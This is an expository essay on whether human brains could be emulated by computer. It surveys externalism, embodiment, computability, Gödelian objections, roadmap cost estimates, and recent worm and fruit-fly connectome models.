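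Other philosophers extended the argument from words to thoughts. If Oscar believes that water is wet and his double believes that XYZ is wet, they have different beliefs. Tyler Burge added a case in which only other people's use of a word varies. A man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only joints. If everyone else had used the word "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including his, the same man with the same history would have had a different, true belief.

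Philosophers call this view *content externalism*, and many reject it. Tim Crane objects that Burge's man has the same concept, the wider one, in both situations, since he is disposed to behave the same way in both. *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate* (Gertler 2012) cites a 2009 survey indicating that a bare majority of philosophers considered themselves externalists.

Even if Putnam is right, thoughts could still be inside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* uses Donald Davidson's example of sunburn. A mark on the skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn is still on the skin. Twin Earth challenges the skull claim, because identical brains go with different thoughts. It doesn't challenge the copying claim, because Oscar and his double behave in exactly the same way. An emulation of Oscar's brain could plan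 a canal as well as he could, whether or not its word "water" still referred to water.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that things outside the body can take part in thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second, but choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, people would readily call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers think that the button's location outside the skull is no reason to treat it differently.

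They then apply the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was there even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also had the belief before he looked, and that part of it was in the notebook. They list four features that make this plausible. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They are less sure that the last is necessary.

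One objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, so he perceives the address rather than remembering it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes the notebook is outside the mind, which is the point in dispute. If Otto and his notebook form one system, information passing between them moves within the mind. A critic could answer that something can cause thoughts without being part of the thinker. The philosopher Ned Block makes this kind of objection to theories that include the body in perception.

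Engineers would not need to settle that dispute, because the copying claim is false of Otto however philosophers decide to use the word "belief". Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who is physically the same from the skin inwards but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. He walks to the wrong place, whereas the two men in Putnam's case behave identically. A copy of Otto's brain without the notebook would therefore not do what Otto does.

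The remedy is to copy Otto's notebook as well. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum, who is sceptical about brain emulation for other reasons, calls the extended mind and similar theories a small roadblock at most. They restrict the surroundings in which an emulation could work, not the hardware it could run on. Anyone able to copy a whole brain could presumably also supply inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with. Copying intelligence would take more than a notebook, because people multiply on paper, develop ideas by writing, and depend on books and on one another. A copy of an engineer's brain with no drawings, library or colleagues would probably be a worse engineer than the original.

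### Whether a brain needs a living body

Thompson and Cosmelli make a more demanding case for the body. They defend the *enactive* view, on which consciousness is part of how a whole organism keeps itself alive and deals with its surroundings. Their main opponent is Block, who holds that the right brain state would bring the experience with it, however that state came about. Philosophers often illustrate this idea by imagining that scientists keep a brain alive in a vat while a computer sends its nerves the signals a body would send. Thompson and Cosmelli ask what such a vat would have to do.

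The vat would have to cushion the brain in fluid, clear away waste, and supply blood or a substitute, adjusting the flow wherever neurons became more active. The brain generates much of its activity by itself, so no outside operator could set the supply in advance, and the brain would have to help regulate the pumps, as it now helps regulate the heart and lungs. For the brain to see normally, the signals in the optic nerve would have to change with every eye movement it tried to make. The best and probably only way to arrange this is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it can control. The engineers would then have built a substitute body rather than a vat.

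The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had drawn a similar conclusion, adding that a brain with imitation inputs might have some mind but probably not a normal one. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that if the inputs were exactly right, the brain should work normally, and if they were not, nobody had performed the experiment as described. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that even identical inputs would not keep two brains behaving identically, because brains are extremely sensitive to small differences. But the same sensitivity would make two exact copies of a person with ordinary bodies diverge, and an emulation need not match its original exactly.

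Clark thinks that beliefs can be stored in notebooks, but that the machinery of conscious experience is probably all neural, a view Hanna discusses in *Minding the Body*. One of his arguments is that if experience requires groups of neurons to fire together to within a millisecond, the rest of the body may be too slow to take part. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that light crosses the eye much faster than the brain can build up coordinated activity. They add that the argument would show only that fast brain processes are necessary for experience, not that they are enough.

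Their argument is compatible with one form of the skull claim. They accept that the brain's states might determine experience, even if nobody could hold the brain in those states without a body. But they reject the attempt to explain consciousness by neurons alone. They also say that a substitute body need only function similarly to a human one, and could be made of different material.

A brain emulation would not need everything a body provides for a brain, since a program has no cells to feed. But it would have to include whatever in the rest of the body changes how the brain behaves, such as hormones and the immune signals that affect mood and pain. Nobody knows how much of this matters. It is also unclear whether copying only the brain's neurons would be enough, because its other cells, the glia, seem to contribute to learning and memory.

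Thompson and Cosmelli compare a disembodied brain to a disembodied stomach, which might go through all its usual states but, without food, would not be digesting anything. The comparison is apt if consciousness is, as they believe, a way of regulating life. It is less apt for intelligence measured by behaviour, because whether a proof is correct does not depend on its author having a body.

### Heylighen's isolated AI

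In his reply to Chalmers, Heylighen used similar ideas to argue against an intelligence explosion inside a computer. He holds that intelligence develops from a constant, rich exchange with the world through the senses and action, so an isolated program could not become superintelligent by improving itself. He also argues that such a program would lack values, which would slow any explosion until progress levelled off. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technology.

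Chalmers answered that designers could supply what is missing by giving an AI a robot body and putting it among other intelligent systems, or by simulating a body and its surroundings along with the brain. If values require a rich environment, such an AI would meet that requirement. He accepted that this might take more computing resources than simulating a brain alone. As a cautious guess, he allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another century for the remaining details of the brain, and a third, ending around 2300, for the body and its interactions with the world.

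The reply is convincing for the body. A body is a physical system, so someone who thinks a computer can imitate a brain has little reason to doubt that it could imitate a body. The imitation might not have to be very good, since people who are blind, paralysed or living with an artificial heart can be as intelligent as anyone else. A crude body might, however, change an emulated person's moods.

The reply works for surroundings only where people already know enough to simulate them. A simulated street or office needs no new science, but a simulated laboratory would contain only the physics its programmers had put in. A scientist inside it could find unnoticed consequences of the known laws but could not discover that those laws were wrong. A simulated culture would need simulated people, each about as hard to produce as the first. It would be easier to connect the AI to the real world through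 instruments, robots and conversation.

That connection would limit its speed. Faster thinking does not make crops grow or clinical trials finish sooner, so an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain could spend much of its time waiting for results. Heylighen's argument is therefore a reason to expect slower progress in some fields, though it does not show that superintelligence is impossible. It has less force in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do much of the testing. Programming was also Chalmers's example of an ability that might amplify itself.

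Chalmers also concedes in his reply that a brain alone may not be enough. Simulating a body and a world as well would require a larger system and more resources.

### What emulation and AI in general require

The emulation argument requires only a modest version of the no-soul claim, namely that intelligent behaviour does not depend on anything nonphysical that engineers could not imitate or recreate. Only a strong form of interactive dualism denies this. The argument does not require the skull claim. Even if Putnam is right about water, and Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, an emulated brain with suitable equipment could still design computer chips.

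Brain emulation requires a weaker version of the copying claim, that the brain is the only part engineers must copy in detail and that a generic body and ordinary surroundings can supply the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap makes a similar assumption, but allows that some parts of the body may need simulating too. The assumption is plausible for intelligence, since people can remain intelligent despite extensive bodily damage, but nobody has tested it by emulating a human brain. Reproducing a particular person would be harder, since that person's hormones, habits and notebooks might all matter. Shores notes that Hans Moravec, a roboticist and early advocate of uploading, identified himself with the pattern in his "head and body".

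Of the three claims, a forecast of AI in general requires only the modest version of the no-soul claim. It does not require the skull claim or the copying claim, because engineers can train a program or build a robot without copying a brain, and can add a body, tools and social contact if intelligence turns out to need them. The evolutionary argument does not separate the brain from these things either, because human intelligence evolved in animals that had bodies and lived in groups.

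## Can the activity of a brain be computed?

The emulation argument requires a computer to simulate a brain closely enough for the model to behave as the brain would. This could fail in two ways. Some process in the brain might be uncomputable, and then no program could reproduce it, however fast the machine. Or everything in the brain might be computable in principle, but too complicated for people to measure, model or run on any machine they can build. Mathematics and physics are relevant mainly to the first possibility, and neuroscience and engineering to the second.

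### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical version

In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proposed precise accounts of calculation by rule. A method is *effective* if it is an algorithm that a person could finish with pencil and paper in a finite number of steps. Turing described an imaginary device, the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. The *Church–Turing thesis* is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Turing also showed that one "universal" machine can run the program of any other Turing machine. An ordinary computer is essentially a universal machine with limited memory.

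People often cite the Church-Turing thesis as proof that a computer could simulate a brain. Searle wrote in 1992 that this conclusion "follows trivially", though he denied that such a simulation would have a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), it does not follow. In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations, and the thesis concerns only what such a clerk could calculate. It does not settle whether nature does anything that is beyond the clerk's methods.

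Some well-defined tasks are beyond every Turing machine. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. An imaginary machine could do it if each step took half as long as the one before, as in a speed explosion. Such a machine is logically possible, but the laws of physics probably rule it out.

The emulation argument therefore needs a claim about physics, usually that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each put forward a form of this *physical* Church–Turing thesis in 1985. The thesis includes the accuracy condition because a voltage can presumably take any value in a continuous range. There are more real numbers than programs, so most real numbers have endless decimals that no program can generate.

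The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the physical thesis an open question. In its favour, Turing's student Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that a machine made of discrete parts can compute only what a Turing machine can, provided that its parts are not too small, its signals are not too fast and a few other conditions hold. His argument does not cover continuous systems. Against it, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation could start from a computable state and later behave uncomputably, though nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, also separates the mathematical thesis from the physical one, and defends only a modest version of the physical thesis. Some writers on the singularity take a strong version for granted. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*,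 assumes "without further argument" that the human mind, the body and their surroundings are all computable, though he adds that the assumption is seldom essential to the rest of his discussion.

Brain emulation requires less than the general thesis that every physical process is computable. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), requires only that brain activity is computable or that its uncomputable aspects make no relevant difference to behaviour. An uncomputable wave in a distant galaxy would refute the general thesis but not this weaker one.

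### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version of the difference between simulation and emulation. A system has a state x(t) at each moment, receives inputs I and produces outputs O(t). A rule f turns the present state and input into the next state, and a function g gives the output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own states X(t), rule F and output function G. It *simulates* the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs, within a tolerance. It *emulates* the first if F is also the same rule as f. The two systems may label their states differently, as long as the labels correspond one to one. For instance, a program could store a voltage in volts instead of millivolts.

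Their wording limits the difference between the outputs, but their formula, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, limits the difference between the *states*. Read literally, the formula would disqualify a program with quite different internal workings even as a simulation. The wording fits better with how they and later researchers use the terms.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

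### One neuron, step by step

A neuron receives signals that change the voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike to other cells. The *leaky integrate-and-fire* model reduces the neuron's state to one number, the voltage V.

Suppose that the neuron rests at −70 millivolts (mV), fires at −50 mV and then returns at once to −70 mV. A steady input pushes it towards a level 25 mV above rest, which is −45 mV. Charge leaks out through the membrane, so the voltage rises quickly at first and then more slowly, at a pace set by a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms):

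20 dV/dt = −(V + 70) + 25

Starting from rest, the solution is V(t) = −70 + 25(1 − e^(−t/20)). The neuron fires when V reaches −50, which happens when e^(−t/20) = 1/5. This gives t = 20 ln 5, or about 32.2 ms, so the neuron fires about 31 times a second. With a drive of less than 20 mV, it would never fire.

A computer can replace the smooth curve with steps of 1 ms. At each step the voltage moves one twentieth of the remaining distance towards −45 mV:

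V(t+1) = V(t) + (−45 − V(t))/20

| Time (ms) | Exact voltage (mV) | Voltage in 1 ms steps (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70.00 | −70.00 |
| 1 | −68.78 | −68.75 |
| 10 | −60.16 | −59.97 |
| 20 | −54.20 | −53.96 |
| 31 | −50.31 | −50.10 |
| 32 | −50.05 | −49.84 (fires) |

The program fires at 32 ms, about 0.2 ms early. The errors add up, and by the thirty-first spike, after roughly a second, the program is almost 6 ms ahead. That could matter, because some connections between neurons get stronger or weaker depending on the order of spikes only a few milliseconds apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest assuming that an emulation needs a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 ms. With steps of 0.1 ms, the thirty-first spike is only about a third of a millisecond late, but the program needs ten times as much computation. According to the physical thesis, some step size will always be small enough, but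 it may require more computation than anyone can carry out.

In the formal notation, x(t) is the voltage, I is the drive, f is the stepping rule together with the reset, and g gives 1 for a spike and 0 otherwise. A clock that ticked every 32 ms would match the neuron's output for this one input. If the drive rose to 40 mV, the neuron would fire after 20 ln 2, or about 14 ms, but the clock would still tick every 32 ms. A longer program could use a table to look up the right interval for every steady drive. That program would simulate the neuron for those inputs but would not emulate it, because nothing in the program would correspond to a voltage rising towards a threshold.

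The stepping program emulates the equation, which leaves out most of a real neuron. It omits branches with different voltages, the opening and closing of ion channels, the recovery period after a spike, and hormones. The connections between these model neurons do not change with experience, so a brain made of them could not learn. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, whose comparison the roadmap uses, counted how many features of real firing various models reproduce. The basic integrate-and-fire model reproduces 3 and needs 5 arithmetic operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents ion channels, reproduces 19 and needs 1,200 operations. Izhikevich's own model reproduces 21 and needs only 13 operations, though its variables do not represent anything in the cell's biophysics. A model that needs little computation can therefore reproduce firing patterns very well, which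 is enough if only firing patterns matter. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) holds that integrate-and-fire neurons are almost certainly too simple even for an insect.

### The roadmap's assumptions

Computability is the first of six scientific assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom list. The second, *non-organicism*, is that modelling a brain requires understanding its parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole. A programmer can step the neuron above through its cycle without knowing what thought it contributes to. If rhythms across the cortex help to bind ideas together, a correct model of the cells will produce those rhythms even if the programmer does not expect them. Researchers would still need enough theory to know which data to collect and to recognise when a model had gone wrong.

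*Scale separation* is the assumption that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level below which the details make no functional difference. Computers have such a level, so an emulator of an old console can reproduce its logic and ignore the currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids have no such level, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Whether a brain has one is an empirical question. Stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it has sensed, so small disturbances sometimes grow. This is a reason to model individual neurons, but it does not show that individual molecules matter. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it a central unresolved question which biological details to include, such as glial cells, particular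 proteins and the chemicals that modulate neurons.

*Component tractability* means that people can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to model them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes the scan of a particular brain from the rules by which its neurons compute, and notes that a perfect scan is useless without the rules. Observing a brain's activity may not be enough to find them. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that different circuits can produce identical activity, so experimenters also have to stimulate some neurons and record how others respond. This is a practical obstacle and does not indicate that the rules are uncomputable.

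*Simulation tractability* is the assumption that people can build a computer able to run the model. The last assumption, *brain-centeredness*, is that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. The spinal cord, for example, has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain, so including it would add little computation. Some learning takes place in the cord, so an emulation with a standard cord instead of the person's own might be almost paralysed for months while it adapted, though it could presumably still do mathematics.

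Attempts at emulation would test many of these assumptions. Repeated failures that no one could explain would be some evidence that the brain does something uncomputable. A single failure would be weak evidence, since a protein left out of the model or a bad scan could produce a similar failure.

### Levels of detail and what they would cost

The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels at which someone might model a brain.

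| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing states of connections |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within cells |
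| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins are assembled |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are |
| 10 | Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

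The neuron in the worked example belongs to level 4. Levels further down the table require less insight into how the brain works but far more computing power. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. These were expert opinions, which nobody could check against a working emulation.

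For those middle levels, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate a human brain in real time. They then extended trends in computer prices to find when a million dollars would buy enough processing power. They got the earlier dates from the trend for supercomputers and the later dates from the trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | Quantities to update | Steps per second | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Year affordable |
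|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2044 or 2087 |

The level 4 figure should be 10¹⁹ operations a second, not 10¹⁸, because it assumes 10 operations for each of 10¹⁵ connections, 1,000 times a second. On their trends, this factor of ten delays the date by about four to six years. The uncertainty about which level is needed matters more, because moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computation by about a million.

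The date of 2019 was too early in any case. In 2023, 14,012 graphics processors took 65 seconds to simulate each second of activity in a spiking network on the scale of a human brain, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). Memory and communication are now greater difficulties than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one leading graphics processor can perform. But the model also needs one or two terabytes of memory, and in 2025 such a processor had at most 0.288 terabytes. The data must therefore be spread over several processors, and passing signals between them takes time.

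The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now believe human brain emulation is "a matter of when, not if", and puts it a few decades away. This forecast about feasibility depends heavily on the brain having a level of detail that is convenient to simulate. The objections that follow mostly concern whether brain activity can be computed at all.

### Chaos, noise and continuous quantities

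In a chaotic system, tiny differences between starting states grow until they produce quite different results. Even three connected neurons can behave this way. Since nobody can measure a brain's state exactly, a model of a chaotic brain would eventually drift outside any fixed tolerance. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that such a brain could not be simulated by their own strict definition.

Defenders of brain emulation propose a weaker standard than an exact match, under which a model is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Neurons are noisy, yet people can think coherently, so thinking cannot depend on every cell following one exact path. A model that met this standard would behave in a way the original brain might have. Similarly, weather models can produce realistic storms without predicting which day next month it will rain. This standard is enough for the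 emulation argument, which does not require an exact match, but not for predicting what a particular person will say next year.

Noise also weakens the objection that brains use continuous quantities and computers do not. Sixteen binary digits can distinguish 65,536 values, enough to divide a range of 100 mV into steps of about 1.5 microvolts, whereas the background noise in electrical recordings from the brain is tens of microvolts. In theory, a system that used infinitely precise quantities could compute things a Turing machine cannot, but it is hard to see how cells could preserve the extra digits amid the random motion of their molecules.

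If randomness helps the brain function, a program can include it by using a random number generator or a physical source of randomness attached to the computer. This would not work if the noise only looked random but carried some hidden influence on behaviour. Current observations do not rule out such an influence, but nothing known about the brain requires one.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any such system S that includes basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence G that in effect means "S cannot prove this sentence". If S is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

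The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that minds are consequently not machines, and Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. In outline:

1. Suppose that some program produces exactly the mathematical truths that human mathematicians can establish.
2. That program corresponds to a formal system S, with its own sentence G.
3. S cannot prove G, but mathematicians can see that G is true.
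4. So the program does not match the mathematicians after all.

The dispute is mostly about the third step. Gödel's proof shows that *if* S is consistent, G is true, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To assert G itself, a mathematician has to know that S is consistent. This may be easy when S is a short list of axioms, but nobody could read through a program that represents a hundred billion neurons, let alone check it for contradictions.

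Lucas answered that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind must already accept that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. But people hold contradictory beliefs without concluding that two and two make five. Turing had pointed out in the 1940s that such results apply to machines that never make mistakes and have little bearing on machines that sometimes do. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors and that he was concerned with what they can establish beyond doubt. Mathematicians would still need to know that the procedure that produces their firmest convictions is sound, and it is not clear how they could know this about their own brains.

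The argument also confuses two levels of description. An emulation follows exact rules for updating voltages, but the mathematician it models may still guess, make mistakes and change her mind. Gödel's theorem limits what a given formal system can prove about arithmetic, but it does not prevent an emulated mathematician from being persuaded by the same reasons as the original and typing "G is true".

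Penrose adds a proposal about physics to his logical argument. He and Hameroff suggest that quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, do something uncomputable. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can, though it does some tasks much faster. Penrose therefore looks to a future theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity.

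The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that the quantum states in Penrose's proposal would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds at most, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect neurons. Defenders answer that cells may have ways of protecting these states. Until someone finds such states affecting how neurons fire, the case for Penrose's physics depends mainly on the argument from Gödel, which is weak.

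If the brain worked as an ordinary quantum computer, its activity would be computable in principle, but a conventional computer could not emulate it in practice. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that if each of 10¹⁶ microtubules held one quantum bit, a conventional computer would need 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits to emulate them. That number is finite, but no computer with that many bits could exist, so engineers would have to use quantum hardware.

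### Dreyfus on rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not work by applying rules to facts. An experienced driver or chess player responds to the whole situation and usually cannot state a rule that would produce the same response. Rules also need interpreting. To determine whether a rule applies, a program must recognise what kind of situation it is in, and if that takes further rules, those will need interpreting too. He concluded that programs built from explicit facts and rules would never acquire human common sense.

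Dreyfus's criticism of the AI of his time was perceptive, but it concerns models at level 1 of the roadmap. An emulation at level 4 or 5 has rules for membranes but none for driving, and any skill it had would come from the interaction of billions of cells, as it does in people. Dreyfus drew the relevant distinction himself when he observed that planets obey laws without following rules. Someone can accept everything he wrote about expertise and still think that a computer could calculate what an expert's neurons will do.

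### Microphysics and states that nobody can copy

According to Awret, the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky denies Chalmers's claim that an algorithm can imitate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and concludes that the emulation argument gives no good reason to expect AI soon. If Plotnitsky is right, Chalmers cannot argue from the computability of physics to the computability of brains. But the emulation argument could rely on scale separation instead. Astronomers predict eclipses without modelling the Moon's atoms, and a brain model could likewise leave out most of the microphysics if its effects on neurons amount to noise. Plotnitsky's objection would then defeat the argument only if the brain has no scale below which details can be ignored, which is a question for neuroscience.

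A computer may also be able to simulate a system even if some questions about that system are uncomputable. Physicists have shown that no algorithm can decide, for every material in a certain idealised class, whether there is a gap above its lowest energy level. Similarly, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop, though anyone can run the program. There may be no general way to work out whether a mind would ever reach some decision, but a computer might still be able to simulate that mind from one moment to the next.

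The quantum objection that physicists have most reason to take seriously is that a brain may be impossible to copy. The *no-cloning theorem* of quantum mechanics implies that no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In 1932 the physicist Niels Bohr suggested that anyone who tried to trace the part played by single atoms in an animal's life would kill the animal first. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether such limits prevent an outsider from scanning, copying and predicting a human brain, which he considers an unsolved scientific question. The limits would matter only if microscopic details that nobody can copy grew into differences in what a person does, and if those details were so unpredictable that an observer could not even assign reliable probabilities to the results. Aaronson develops this picture in detail but remains sceptical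 of it.

Some medical evidence suggests that a copy could leave out much of what is in the original brain. People have recovered after near-drowning in icy water temporarily stopped their brain activity, so memory and character do not depend on continuous activity. This does not settle Aaronson's question, because the molecules in those brains stayed in place and may have preserved whatever they stored.

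Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating "some brain-like entity" that could pass for a person in conversation. If Bohr was right, nobody could make a copy that reliably did what the original would have done, which would matter greatly to anyone hoping to be uploaded. But the emulation argument requires only the brain-like entity. Researchers could fill in the details they could not copy with plausible values, producing a slightly different person who could still design computers.

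## What have brain simulations shown so far?

Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a few small nervous systems and built models that reproduce some of what the animals do. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten aspects of realism and found that some aspects were missing from all of them. These models are still the best available test of whether copying a brain's parts reproduces what the brain does.

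### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. In 1986 biologists published its *connectome*, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. The work took 15 years and combined tissue from several worms. The map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that affects another, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

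Researchers have a complete map of a worm's neural connections but not yet a complete model of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls. But signals travelled only from its neurons to its body, so it could not react to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added signals in the other direction. Its 136 model neurons, with 14 kinds of ion channel, control a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does. Its designers could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings. Because the map does not show how strong the connections are, they adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

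BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only this one kind of movement. Real worms also search for a preferred temperature, learn which smells go with food, and sleep. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can carry signals between neurons not connected by a synapse, but no worm simulation includes neuropeptides.

Experiments on living worms suggest that this omission matters. Researchers switched on individual neurons with light and recorded how other neurons in the head responded, measuring how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons. *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022) reports that signals often took routes the anatomy did not predict, because some travel outside the synapses. The measurements also predicted the spontaneous activity of resting worms better than the wiring did.

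Other researchers have ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks predicted a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to extend this to about two minutes. Even those networks would simulate the worm's brain rather than emulate it.

Sceptics about brain emulation often point out that biologists mapped the nervous system of the worm C. elegans forty years ago and still cannot emulate the animal. This is good evidence that emulation takes more than a wiring diagram, but poor evidence that neurons do anything uncomputable, because for most of that time nobody could measure the strengths of the connections or the activity of many neurons at once.

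### The fruit fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists map a fruit fly's brain and are thinking ahead* (2024). The researchers cut the brain into thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

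The neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model. They gave every neuron the same integrate-and-fire rule. If neuron *j* makes n synapses onto neuron *i*, the strength of that connection in the model is

w = W × s × n

where s is +1 if neuron *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The constant W is the same for the whole brain, and it was the only number the researchers fitted. They chose it so that when the neurons that taste sugar fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fires at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

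They then left W unchanged and activated other sensory neurons in the model, including some that taste water or bitter substances and some that detect movements of the antennae. They noted which neurons responded, and which responses disappeared when they switched off a particular neuron. To check the results, they recorded from real flies and silenced or activated the same neurons in them. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions were correct. One new prediction was that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

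A single constant cannot account for the model's performance on 164 predictions, so most of its success must come from the map. However, the predictions concern simple reactions, mostly in the feeding and antenna-cleaning circuits, which biologists already understood well. The model's neurons are silent until researchers stimulate some of them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also omits gap junctions and treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other neurons. It cannot represent hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way whether or not the fly has just eaten.

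A model of part of the fly's visual system tests the wiring more directly. Lappalainen and colleagues took the connections among about 45,000 neurons from anatomical maps, then trained the remaining properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. The model's neurons came to respond most strongly to particular directions of motion, as real ones had in earlier experiments. This result depended heavily on the correct wiring and on which synapses excite and which inhibit.

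### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of the fly walking around a virtual world. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon combined a published model of a fly's body with a connectome and part of the visual system. It joined them using *deep reinforcement learning*, which trains an artificial neural network by rewarding it for doing a task well. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who also works on connectome models, objected that a random network joined to the body in this way might make it walk too. Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to check. Shiu conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

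Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how little a walking fly proves. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body:

1. In the body, 148 sensors measured the positions and movements of its parts.
2. The program mixed these signals at random and passed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons.
3. Activity spread through the worm's 302 neurons along the connections in its connectome, whose strengths stayed fixed.
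4. An artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators that moved the fly's six legs.

Brunton and colleagues trained only the translator, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real flies. The resulting creature walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and have fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. The researchers conclude that a model can behave like an animal even if it works differently inside.

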